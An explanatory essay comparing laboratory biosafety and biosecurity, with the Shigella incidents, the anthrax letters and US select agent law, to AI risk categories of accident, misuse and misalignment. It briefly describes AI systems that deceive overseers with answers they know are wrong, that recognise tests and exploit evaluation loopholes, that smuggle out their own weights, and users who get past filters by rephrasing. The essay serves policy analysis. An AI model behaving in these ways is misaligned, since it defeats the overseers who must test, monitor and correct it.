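# The biosafety versus biosecurity distinction as a precedent for AI risk categories

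## What biosafety and biosecurity mean, and the AI categories compared with them

In laboratories, biosafety means preventing accidental harm from the organisms kept there, and biosecurity means preventing their theft and deliberate misuse. Suppose a hospital laboratory keeps a culture of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes gastroenteritis. A technician may get a trace of it on her hands, forget to wash them and fall ill a few days later, which would be a biosafety failure. Somebody may also steal the tube and use it to make other people ill, which would be a biosecurity failure. Both cases involve the same bacterium and could make the same number of people ill, but they require different safeguards. Locking the freezer helps prevent theft but doesn't protect the technician, who needs a key for her job and has to wash her hands to avoid infection.

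Both kinds of harm have happened. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of the evidence for laboratory precautions, ranks shigellosis among the most common laboratory-acquired infections. Cases are probably underreported because the illness clears up by itself and its source is hard to trace. The most detailed descriptions come from British clinical laboratories in the 1980s, where most of the infections happened during routine work and staff handled the bacteria on an open bench without gloves.

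The deliberate case happened in Dallas in October 1996, when contaminated pastries in a break room at St. Paul Medical Center made a dozen laboratory workers ill, according to FMLink's *How Vulnerable are Americans to Terrorism?*. *Outbreak of Shigella dysenteriae Type 2 Among Laboratory Workers* (Kolavic, Kimura and colleagues, 1997) reports that samples from eight people contained an identical strain, which matched the bacteria in a partly eaten muffin. Outbreak Database's *1997 Outbreak of Shigella dysenteriae Infections Due to Intentional Poisoning, Texas* (which dates the event a year late) gives the laboratory's own stock culture as the likely source. If so, these workers fell ill from their own laboratory's bacteria, much as the British technicians had, and more careful bench work would not have protected them.

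The *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) of the World Health Organization (WHO) defines biosafety as the "containment principles, technologies and practices" that prevent "unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". The usual starting point for laboratory biosecurity is WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006), which defines it as "the protection, control and accountability for valuable biological materials" to prevent their "unauthorized access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release". The word "laboratory" is needed because farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" to mean keeping out pests and diseases.

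Biosafety and biosecurity also differ in what they protect. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes biosafety as protecting workers, the community and the environment from infectious agents, whereas laboratory biosecurity protects the agents from people who might lose, steal or misuse them.

Distinguishing biosafety and biosecurity by intent is a good summary, but it was slightly wrong about biosecurity from the start. The 2006 definition includes "loss", which can be accidental, as when a courier leaves a package in a taxi. The "valuable biological materials" it covers include vaccine strains and extraterrestrial samples, and some of these materials pose no threat but need protection for their scientific or historical value. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) reworded the definition to cover both accidental and intentional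 unauthorised access.

### Containment and the vocabulary of risk

Biosafety failures can have effects well beyond the infected worker. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004, and according to WHO, the economic damage and scientific alarm that followed pushed governments to improve their biosafety policies.

The main defence against this is containment, meaning the physical design and working practices that keep an agent away from workers and the public. A biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure for handling infectious material, forms one barrier, and the room and building around it form another. US laboratories grade containment in four biosafety levels, and ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements* lists what each adds to the one below. Level 1 is for organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and it requires little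 more than a door, a sink and protective clothing. At level 2, for moderate-risk agents, staff use a cabinet for any procedure that could splash or create an aerosol. Level 3 is for agents that may travel through the air and kill, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and it requires a sealed room with two interlocked doors and air that flows inward. Level 4 is for work with the most dangerous agents, such as the viruses that cause Ebola disease and smallpox. Staff work in a separate building or an isolated zone, wear air-supplied suits or use sealed cabinets, and shower on the way out.

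The lead scientist and the institution's biosafety staff and committee choose a biosafety level for a project and its procedures, not for the organism alone. They first assess the risk by asking how the organism causes disease, how small a dose is enough to infect, how many species it infects, what the laboratory plans to do with it and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the American manual of biosafety practice, is advisory rather than regulatory and treats this kind of assessment as its core principle. None of these questions concerns who might want the sample, so a laboratory can choose the right level without knowing whether anyone plans to steal it. Restricted access at the higher levels will still keep some intruders out.

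A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The *Shigella* culture is a hazard even while it sits in the freezer. A *threat* is a person or group with both the intention and the ability to cause harm, such as a dismissed employee with a grudge and a key card that still works. Cancelling the card removes much of the employee's ability to cause harm, but not the grudge. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that allows harm to occur, such as a freezer whose contents nobody has counted for a year, so that a missing tube would go unnoticed.

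An *insider* is someone with authorised access who uses it to cause harm, such as a technician who takes home a tube she was allowed to handle at work. Locks are of limited use against insiders because they are already allowed in. The University of North Carolina (UNC) *Biological Safety Manual* instead recommends that facilities keep track of their stocks and set up, in advance, a way to report worrying behaviour. If the Dallas poisoner worked at the laboratory, he or she was an insider.

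A *near miss* is an incident that caused no harm but could have. For example, a tube breaks inside a biosafety cabinet, but the cabinet contains the release and nobody inhales anything. WHO wants staff to report such events so that the institution can fix the weakness before it causes harm. In a security near miss, a guard might find a storeroom door propped open in the morning, and an inventory check then shows that nothing is missing.

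### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Work on AI risks uses similar categories. An *AI accident* is harm that no person intended, caused by an AI system through error, malfunction or poor design. *AI misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from advanced AI, with examples of accidents (which it calls mistakes), misuse and misalignment. In the accident example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. In the misuse example, a hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In the misalignment example, a system gives confident answers that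 stand up to its human overseers' scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. The paper adds a fourth area, structural risks, for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one is at fault. These harms have no obvious place under biosafety or biosecurity either.

The grid accident looks like a biosafety problem. It involves no adversary, and Shah and colleagues suggest remedies that would make sense to a biosafety officer: test the system, introduce it in stages, check its decisions before they reach the equipment, and keep it away from situations where a single error would be ruinous. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their paper's scope. In laboratory biology, by contrast, accidents were the established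 concern by the 1960s, decades before WHO wrote separate guidance on biosecurity.

Misuse looks like a biosecurity problem because a person with bad aims needs access to something dangerous, so the proposed defences focus on controlling access. Developers can reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users, watch for suspicious requests and prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who has them run the model). These defences resemble biosecurity measures such as locking a freezer and keeping a list of people allowed to open it.

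*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, with safety covering unintentional failures and security covering deliberate attacks. It also gives a practical reason for the distinction, which is that funders and other organisations need to know which kind of risk their money goes to.

### Where misalignment goes

Misalignment is harder to classify. The argument for grouping it with accidents is that no human wants the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* accordingly lists misaligned objectives beside software bugs and specification errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, makes a similar choice. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions, it lists loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, next to an entry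 on fabricated information and flawed code.

However, containment relies on the hazard behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking it, as a *Shigella* culture does. The same international report finds, on evidence published before December 2025, that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. So dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model can do this, passing a test is weaker evidence than it would be for an air filter, and more tests of the same kind may not help much.

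Shah and colleagues do the opposite and classify misalignment by behaviour. They give its key driver as "The AI is an adversary". Part of their defence, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limit what it can access and monitor what it does. This deals with the inspector problem, because security staff already assume that the other side is watching them.

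But it fits badly in other places. A developer makes its model, whereas a laboratory does not make its insiders, and the first line of defence in the DeepMind paper is to train the model so that it does not acquire the wrong aims. Guarding a freezer involves nothing comparable. The word "adversary" also implies less than it seems to. Shah and colleagues say that misaligned systems cause harm "knowingly", but they use the word very broadly, to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught the model to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. WHO's 2024 definition of a threat requires *malicious* intention, and many of the systems that Shah and colleagues have in mind would have the ability to do harm but no malice.

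Misalignment is like an accident in that no person intends the harm, but like an attack in that the source of the harm may work against the safeguards. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are not mutually exclusive or exhaustive. They describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. This would be both misalignment and misuse, and they suggest applying the defences for both.

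Some of the trouble may come from using intent as the dividing line. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) instead separates the two fields by what they protect. It treats safety as concerned with the undesirable consequences of AI failures, and security as concerned with protecting particular components, properties or functions of a system. A misaligned model could then fall under both fields without contradiction. Safety staff would worry about what happens if it fails, and security staff about whether it can tamper with the monitor. The paper also points out that security is often a precondition for safety.

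Dividing AI risks into categories also causes problems if reducing one risk increases another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that efforts to prevent misalignment and misuse can conflict in this way. An AI system that reliably does what people want is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it may also be a better tool for someone who wants to do harm. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but argue that alignment need not do so in principle. If they are right, a team that works only on misalignment could do its job well and make the misuse team's job harder, without either team noticing.

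### What the line should follow

AI developers and governments have to choose whether to divide their work on risk by intent, by consequence, by how the hazard behaves, or not at all, and experience with biosafety and biosecurity is relevant to that choice. It affects which office receives an incident report and what expertise the staff there have. A division by intent would send the infected technician and the Dallas poisoning to different offices, while a division by consequence might send them to the same one. A division by the hazard's behaviour would probably separate the *Shigella* culture from a model that recognises when it is being tested.

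There are five competing views. Some people want to keep accidents and deliberate acts separate. For example, *What is Biosecurity*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines biosecurity by deliberate misuse and leaves accidents to biosafety. A second view, found in WHO's 2024 guidance, is that one system should manage both, because laboratory biosecurity is "inseparable from biosafety". A third is that the severity of the possible harm should decide how closely people supervise the work, whatever the cause. A fourth is that adaptive hazards, which change in response to the measures used against them, should have their own category, whether or not they intend anything. Finally, some critics think AI differs so much from pathogens that its categories shouldn't come from biology.

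## How biosecurity became a separate regime after 2001

Laboratories had safety rules long before they had security rules because their own staff kept falling ill. From the 1940s, two American researchers, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, surveyed laboratories about infections caught at work. By 1976 Pike had collected nearly 4,000 cases, fewer than a fifth of which followed a known accident. Telling workers to take more care would therefore not have helped much, so biosafety came to rely on barriers that work even when nobody notices an error, such as ventilated cabinets and rooms with inward airflow.

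Scientists then applied the same approach to hazards that had not yet hurt anyone. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Researchers had already postponed some of these experiments because they did not know how dangerous the results would be. The participants concluded that most of the work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on that principle in 1976. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

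Separate institutions dealt with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from making or stockpiling them, came into force a month after Asilomar. NTI describes biosecurity in this period as largely the business of defence ministries, with little oversight of laboratories outside government until the mid-1990s. The first edition of the CDC and NIH biosafety manual, published in 1984, set out the four biosafety levels to protect laboratory workers from infection. Because biosafety officers focused on accidents and defence ministries on foreign governments, hardly anyone was responsible for stopping a private citizen from obtaining plague bacteria.

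In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. He was a former member of Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. A court convicted him of fraud because he had lied about why he wanted the bacteria. At the time, laboratories did not have to register before shipping human pathogens within the United States or report the shipments, according to a history by the Federal Select Agent Program (2023), which now regulates such materials.

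Congress closed part of this gap in April 1996, in a section of the antiterrorism law that followed the Oklahoma City bombing. The law required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, which became known as select agents, and to register the laboratories that sent or received them. It also made it a federal crime to threaten, attempt or conspire to use a biological weapon, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996* (1996). But the registration rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never sent them anywhere did not have to tell the government.

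### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven people had the skin form and eleven had the inhaled form, which killed five of them.

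The FBI took seven years to settle on a suspect. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, took his own life in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges. The Justice Department (2010) closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. No jury heard the evidence, but Jeffrey Taylor, the US attorney in Washington, said that prosecutors could have proved Ivins's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He added, in remarks that Government Technology quotes, that the law would have presumed Ivins innocent until they did.

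Some of that evidence was microbiological, and the FBI asked the National Research Council to review it. The letters contained the Ames strain of the anthrax bacterium. The army institute had received this strain from Texas in 1981, and laboratories around the world later shared it, so the strain alone couldn't identify the source. Investigators collected samples from these laboratories and looked for a few genetic variants they had found in the letters. The results pointed to RMR-1029, a flask of spores the army institute had kept since 1997.

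The National Research Council found that this result was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in other cultures, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The instructions for preparing samples were also too loose to ensure that every laboratory prepared them the same way. The council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link to the flask. Its chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The council did not review the rest of the criminal investigation and took no view on the guilt of Ivins or anyone else.

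Greenberger (2009), in *Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories*, told a Senate subcommittee that the forensic evidence for an insider at Fort Detrick was "very strong." The council's report later made it harder to describe the microbiological evidence that way, and the insider explanation now depends heavily on detective work that the council did not assess. But the government didn't need a criminal standard of proof to decide how to guard its laboratories. If an insider probably carried out the attack, the government had reason to ask whether its safeguards would stop another one.

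### Why an insider gets past containment

Containment depends on the worker's cooperation. A technician in a level 3 laboratory shuts both doors, reports a torn glove and records what she has used because she doesn't want to fall ill and has nothing to hide. A colleague who plans to steal a pathogen has the same key and training. His protective equipment keeps him healthy during the theft, and inward airflow doesn't stop him from carrying a tube out in his pocket. He may also fill in the stock records, which would let him hide the loss.

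An inventory check can miss a theft of bacteria, because a thief can take a trace from a tube, leave the tube in place and grow more. The National Research Council noted that if the anthrax letters did derive from the army flask, somebody must have grown more material from a sample of it. AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place.

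Measures against insiders therefore have to cover who needs access, what is known about those people, and whether their colleagues have noticed anything worrying. But Congress wrote its main biosecurity laws in 2001 and 2002, years before the FBI named Ivins. Those laws mostly govern who may hold dangerous agents, and rules about the conduct of trusted scientists came a decade later.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

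Congress passed its first response in October 2001, while people were still falling ill. Section 817 of the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes such as research do not reasonably justify. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. Federal law already punished people who kept such agents for use as a weapon, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose. The new offence removed that requirement. The law exempted organisms still in their natural environment, so it did not apply to a farmer whose soil contained anthrax spores.

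The Act also barred "restricted persons" from possessing, shipping or receiving select agents, again with a maximum of ten years in prison. It defined eight groups:

- people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- people convicted of such a crime;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- foreigners in the country illegally;
- people whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent (the Act's term is "mental defective") or committed to a mental institution;
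- nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents;
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Biosecurity After 2001* describes this section as the first to address the possession of select agents. Membership in most of the eight groups is a matter of record, so the rule is quick to apply and hard to dispute. Greenberger pointed out that the Act allowed no exemptions or appeals, and he reported complaints from medical research institutions that could not make a case for individual foreign scientists. The rule also applies only to people whose past already counts against them, so a long-serving army scientist with a clean record would pass.

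### The Bioterrorism Act

The larger change came in June 2002 with the U.S. Bioterrorism Act (*107th Congress Public Law 188*, 2002), which extended regulation from shipping select agents to possessing them.

The Act begins by requiring the health secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to review the list at least every two years. The secretary must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, how it reaches people, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children. These criteria closely resemble the questions a biosafety officer asks when choosing a containment level. The Act was meant to stop terrorists, but its named criteria mainly concern how much harm an agent could do, and none explicitly addresses who might want it. The *Shigella*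 strain from the Dallas poisoning is not on the list, so the select agent rules would not have applied to it.

Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent must register and show a lawful purpose. The government keeps a national database of who holds which agents and where, including details that help identify a strain and its source. Such a database would have helped the FBI in 2001, when it had to build its own collection of Ames samples, partly by subpoena. Clinical and diagnostic laboratories are exempt for agents they find in patients' specimens if they report the agents and then transfer or destroy them as the regulations require.

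A registered institution may give access to the agents only to people with a legitimate need. It must submit their names to the health secretary and the Attorney General, and resubmit them at least every five years. The Attorney General checks the names against criminal, immigration and national security databases, a process known as a security risk assessment. The institution must refuse access to a restricted person. The health secretary has discretion over whether to allow access to people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorist crimes, knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or acting for a foreign power. Anyone refused access can ask for a review, although the government may rely on secret evidence when disclosure would endanger national security or an investigation.

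The Act requires physical security in proportion to the risk an agent poses, including the risk of terrorism, and leaves the details to regulations. Those regulations require a written security plan for each site and a current inventory of select agents in long-term storage.

The Act sets different reporting rules for missing and escaped material. After a theft or loss, the institution must promptly notify the health secretary and law enforcement. After a release outside the containment area, it must notify the secretary, who alerts public health authorities, and if necessary the public, when the release threatens public health or safety. A missing tube might fall under either rule, depending on whether staff think it left the building or broke on the floor. The secretary receives both kinds of notice and reports on them to Congress every year, so the health department can still compare them.

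The criminal penalties also apply to people who intend no harm. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, as does transferring one to someone the sender has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. The regulator can also fine individuals up to $250,000 and institutions up to $500,000 for breaking the rules. A scientist who knowingly keeps an old culture of a select agent without registration, because she might need it for a paper, has committed the possession offence. The usual definitions separate biosafety from biosecurity by intent, but prosecutors don't have to prove harmful intent to convict her.

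The Act covers safety as well as security, since it also requires proper training and adequate facilities for containing the agents. American biosecurity became a distinct body of rules, but it has no regulator of its own and shares one register and one set of inspectors with safety.

### Which agency does what

The health department delegated its duties to CDC, which had run the 1996 programme. A parallel part of the same law, Public Law 107–188, gave the agriculture department a list of agents that threaten animals, plants and their products, and the department delegated this work to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). CDC and APHIS together run the Federal Select Agent Program. Some agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, threaten both people and livestock and appear on both lists. Congress required a single registration form for these so that laboratories would not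 have to apply twice.

| Body | Main duties |
|---|---|
| CDC | Registers and inspects institutions that hold agents dangerous to people |
| APHIS | Does the same for agents dangerous to animals and plants |
| FBI | Checks individuals and institutions for the Attorney General, and investigates possible crimes |
| The registered institution | Decides who needs access, secures and counts its stocks, trains its staff, and reports thefts, losses and releases |

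Greenberger still called the oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented in 2009, and he wanted one agency to take charge of it.

Under the new system, which came into operation during 2003, every institution working with select agents had to be registered by 12 November. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's history, CDC's earlier programme had been fairly hands-off, and active inspections began only with the new rules. Meanwhile, NIH funding for research on possible biological weapons rose from $25 million in 2001 to $1.7 billion in 2005, by Greenberger's figures. As more laboratories and researchers took up this work, more people gained access to dangerous agents, even though the attack that prompted the funding had probably come from inside a laboratory.

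### Rules for the most dangerous agents

The security risk assessment looks for a disqualifying record, and few applicants have one. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2021 it had 8,367 active assessments and refused access to 22 people. These figures suggest that the check leaves the institution to judge almost everyone who applies, though they don't show how many people never applied because they expected a refusal.

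After the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, President Obama signed an executive order in 2010 that called for officials to rank select agents by risk, consider shortening the list and set physical security standards for the most dangerous ones. In 2012 the Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services created a category called Tier 1. The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* defines it as the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties, or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. How strictly the government regulated an agent now depended partly on how likely it was to be misused, as well as on the damage it could do.

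An institution with Tier 1 agents must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. It must give staff a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or their colleagues, and train them every year to recognise insider threats. These rules more directly address the problem that Ivins is supposed to have posed, because they can reveal a change in somebody who passed every earlier check. They depend on colleagues being willing to report each other, and on managers being able to judge whether someone is dangerous or just unhappy.

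### From American law to international guidance

Most laboratories hold no select agents and learned about biosecurity through manuals. CDC and NIH had added a short appendix on laboratory security to their biosafety manual in 1999, before the anthrax letters. In December 2002, CDC published a longer version for laboratories with select agents. The manual's fifth edition, in 2007, included a chapter on biosecurity, which was advisory for laboratories without select agents. A generation of American biologists had learned to contain organisms from this manual, and it now also covered theft and worrying behaviour by staff.

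WHO took up laboratory biosecurity at about the same time. Its 2004 biosafety manual had a short chapter under that name, although NTI dates the term to WHO's 2006 guidance, which gave the subject a full document and a broader scope. American law starts from a fixed list of agents, whereas WHO left laboratories and governments to decide which materials were valuable enough to protect. This suited WHO, which advises almost every country and has no power to prosecute. It also let laboratories in countries with no select agent law adopt the practice without the criminal penalties.

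### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The American system still has the structure Congress gave it in 2002. In mid-2026 the Federal Select Agent Program listed 63 agents and toxins. A revision that took effect in January 2025 had shortened the list by removing, among others, three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. The latest annual figures, for 2024, show 230 registered institutions and 196 inspections. A separate policy covers which dangerous experiments the government will fund, and President Trump ordered officials to rewrite that policy in May 2025.

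The number of registered institutions has fallen by more than half since the end of 2003, when it was 521, while the number of approved individuals rose from 7,636 in the first year to 8,516 in 2023. The average institution went from roughly 15 approved people to about 36. The work has therefore moved into fewer and larger places, which gives inspectors fewer sites to visit but puts more people who could misuse their access at each one.

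The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public from this work. By 2023 it had received almost 3,600 reports of releases, which include needlesticks and spills, and three of these exposures had made a worker ill. The illness figures are encouraging because a serious infection is fairly likely to be detected. The theft figure is weaker evidence because someone may be able to steal a trace amount without leaving evidence. Attacks using laboratory pathogens were also already so rare that twenty years without one would not be surprising even if the rules had no effect.

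Before 2001, a laboratory mainly had to show that its rooms were suitable and its staff knew how to work in them. Congress then added a list of agents, government checks on the people who handle them, and prison sentences for possessing them outside the rules. An employee can meet the safety requirements without meeting the security requirements, or the reverse. A careful technician with twenty years' experience in high containment may not handle a select agent if she has been convicted of a serious crime. A new graduate with no criminal record can pass the FBI's check in his first week, but should have months of training before working with the agent alone.

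## The case for separating accidents from deliberate acts

People who want to keep biosafety and biosecurity apart think accidents and attacks call for different work, even when the organism is the same. NTI's definition of biosecurity covers only deliberate misuse, but NTI also works on accidents, so it isn't claiming that they matter less.

NTI's own reasons for basing its definition on deliberate misuse are mostly technological. WHO's 2006 definition covers materials inside laboratories, and the American select agent rules cover named organisms. NTI thinks it is getting easier to alter organisms and build new ones, especially since the CRISPR gene-editing technique appeared in 2012. A future attacker might therefore use something that is not on any list and did not come from a laboratory's stocks. NTI's definition still covers that attacker, and NTI says it has also allowed the organisation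 to include AI tools for biological design.

This is a decent argument for a broad definition of biosecurity, but it doesn't explain why NTI leaves accidents out, since new techniques can cause accidents too. Supporters of the split have to rely on practical differences between safety work and security work. They can point to four: attackers look for weak points, security failures may need to stay secret, different people respond, and those responders assign blame differently.

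### An adversary chooses where to attack

A thief can wait for the guard to go on his break, but the break doesn't make a spill more likely. An intruder who finds a good lock on the front door will try the loading bay, so a second lock on the front door adds little. Fixing one source of accidental infection normally reduces the total, because the other sources don't get worse in response.

Suppose a laboratory has two barriers against a release, a ventilated cabinet and a room with inward airflow, and each fails once in every 100 uses. If the failures are independent, meaning that a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely, the chance that both fail together is

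1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 uses, a laboratory that uses them together 10,000 times a year should expect both to fail at the same time about once a year. Adding a third independent barrier of the same quality would reduce the rate at which all of them fail together to one in a million uses.

Even accidental failures may not be independent. If both fans run off the same power supply, and the supply fails once in 1,000 uses, the barriers will fail together at least that often, which is ten times the rate in the calculation. But engineers can look for shared causes like this one, measure how often they occur, and install a second supply.

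Now suppose the two barriers are a locked freezer and a stock record, both meant to prevent theft. Each still fails once in 100 uses, because somebody forgets to turn the key or writes down the wrong number. If a technician who has the key and fills in the record decides to steal a tube, neither barrier is likely to stop her. The risk of theft is therefore roughly the chance that somebody with her access tries, which the figure of 1 in 10,000 does not measure. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, they were a case of this kind.

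A third lock would make no difference if she had the key to that as well. Giving fewer people access would help more, as would requiring two people to open the freezer together, so that a thief needs an accomplice. If 36 people can pass both barriers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the laboratory's risk for that year is about 1 in 280. But nobody knows the real figure for any individual, and it could change after a divorce or a missed promotion. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), which reviewed an official attempt to calculate such risks, questioned how the department had modelled terrorists' behaviour.

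Outsiders can't pass both barriers at will, but they can keep trying. If staff leave a door unlocked one night in 100, a burglar who tries it on a single random night has a 1% chance of getting in. If he tries it every night for 100 nights, his chance is about 63%. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users of AI systems can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A filter's failure rate on a single attempt therefore understates the risk from somebody who makes many.

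*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff, illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This catches random errors but not tampering, because an attacker can calculate a new checksum for the altered message. To catch deliberate changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key the attacker doesn't have.

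The example slightly weakens the case for separate fields, because the authentication code catches random errors too. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption about AI systems, arguing that where developers have to defend against adversaries anyway, the same defences should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. This may often be true of software, but it is much less true of a laboratory, where even the best lock doesn't protect a technician with *Shigella* on her hands. Even in software, the security tool takes more work, because people have to share a key and keep it secret.

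The two kinds of work also need different tests. To check safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues would use a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They would give the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. They would also keep the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. For mistakes, they recommend a staged release, which should reveal common errors, but an attacker can hold back until the system is doing something valuable. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates attacks from unintentional failures for much the same reason, "because threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

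Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, agrees that the methods differ but divides the fields by the direction of harm. For her, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing hostile surroundings from harming the system. She also objects to defining safety as preventing accidents or as making a system do what people intended, because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified.

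Her paper also undermines part of the two-barrier argument. Calculations like the one for the cabinet and the airflow work for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software usually fails because of a design flaw, which is there every time the same conditions come up. If a developer uses two copies of one AI model to check each other's work, both may miss the same error. Multiplying their failure rates could then be as misleading for an accident as for an insider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, although it found little evidence of this in systems in use. So the contrast between random accidents and clever attackers is probably sharper in a laboratory than in AI.

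### Reports, responders and blame

Laboratories become safer when they tell each other what went wrong. If the airflow in a biosafety cabinet fails at one hospital, other hospitals with the same cabinet want to know at once. But a report of a broken storeroom camera is useful to a thief until someone fixes the camera, so security staff have reason to share it with only a few people. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes the same tension in AI. Developers can correct a model more easily when they can see how it reaches its decisions, but publishing that information may also show attackers where the model is weak. One office could handle both kinds of report under two disclosure rules, but it would still have to separate accidents from attacks to know which rule to apply.

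The responders also differ. After an accidental infection, public health staff find the people who were exposed, treat them and help the laboratory fix its procedure. After a deliberate one, they do most of the same things, while the police preserve evidence, look for the culprit and try to prevent a second attack. Shah and colleagues point out that societies already have institutions for preventing severe deliberate harm, including police forces, intelligence services and criminal law. These work partly by stopping attacks and partly by deterring them. The threat of prison does much less to prevent a mistake, because the person making it doesn't know anything is wrong.

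Shah and colleagues also think AI could weaken these institutions by helping attackers avoid detection and by doing work that once required accomplices. If so, work on misuse will need people who understand policing and intelligence, while a team that tests a power-grid controller for errors probably won't need them.

In practice, people may not know at first whether an event was an accident or a deliberate act. The poisoned workers in Dallas had an illness that people also catch through careless laboratory work. Public health staff have to start treating patients before anyone has decided whether to call the police, so an institution with separate offices for accidents and deliberate acts still needs a joint first response.

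The fourth difference concerns blame. A technician who reports that she has pricked herself with a needle needs treatment and perhaps some retraining. If her manager punishes her, the next person may not report an accident. Theft is different, because a laboratory that promised not to punish it would weaken a deterrent. American law doesn't follow this division neatly, since a scientist who knowingly keeps an unregistered select agent can go to prison without meaning any harm. Blame for AI accidents may be harder to assign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when several AI agents interact, it can be difficult to establish when and how a failure happened, and therefore who is liable. In cases of misuse, someone acted deliberately and can be blamed, if investigators can identify them.

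Better alignment could also make AI systems more useful to people with bad aims, which is a further reason to separate accidents from deliberate acts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look to other measures to limit this risk, good governance in particular but also AI control (methods for containing a system that might be misaligned). A company that kept a single score for AI risk might see it improve while its exposure to misuse got worse, a trade-off that separate scores for accidents and misuse would show.

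### Three ways to divide AI risks

Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They say a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use. Their examples of adversaries are all human (hackers, criminal organisations, agents of states and malicious insiders).

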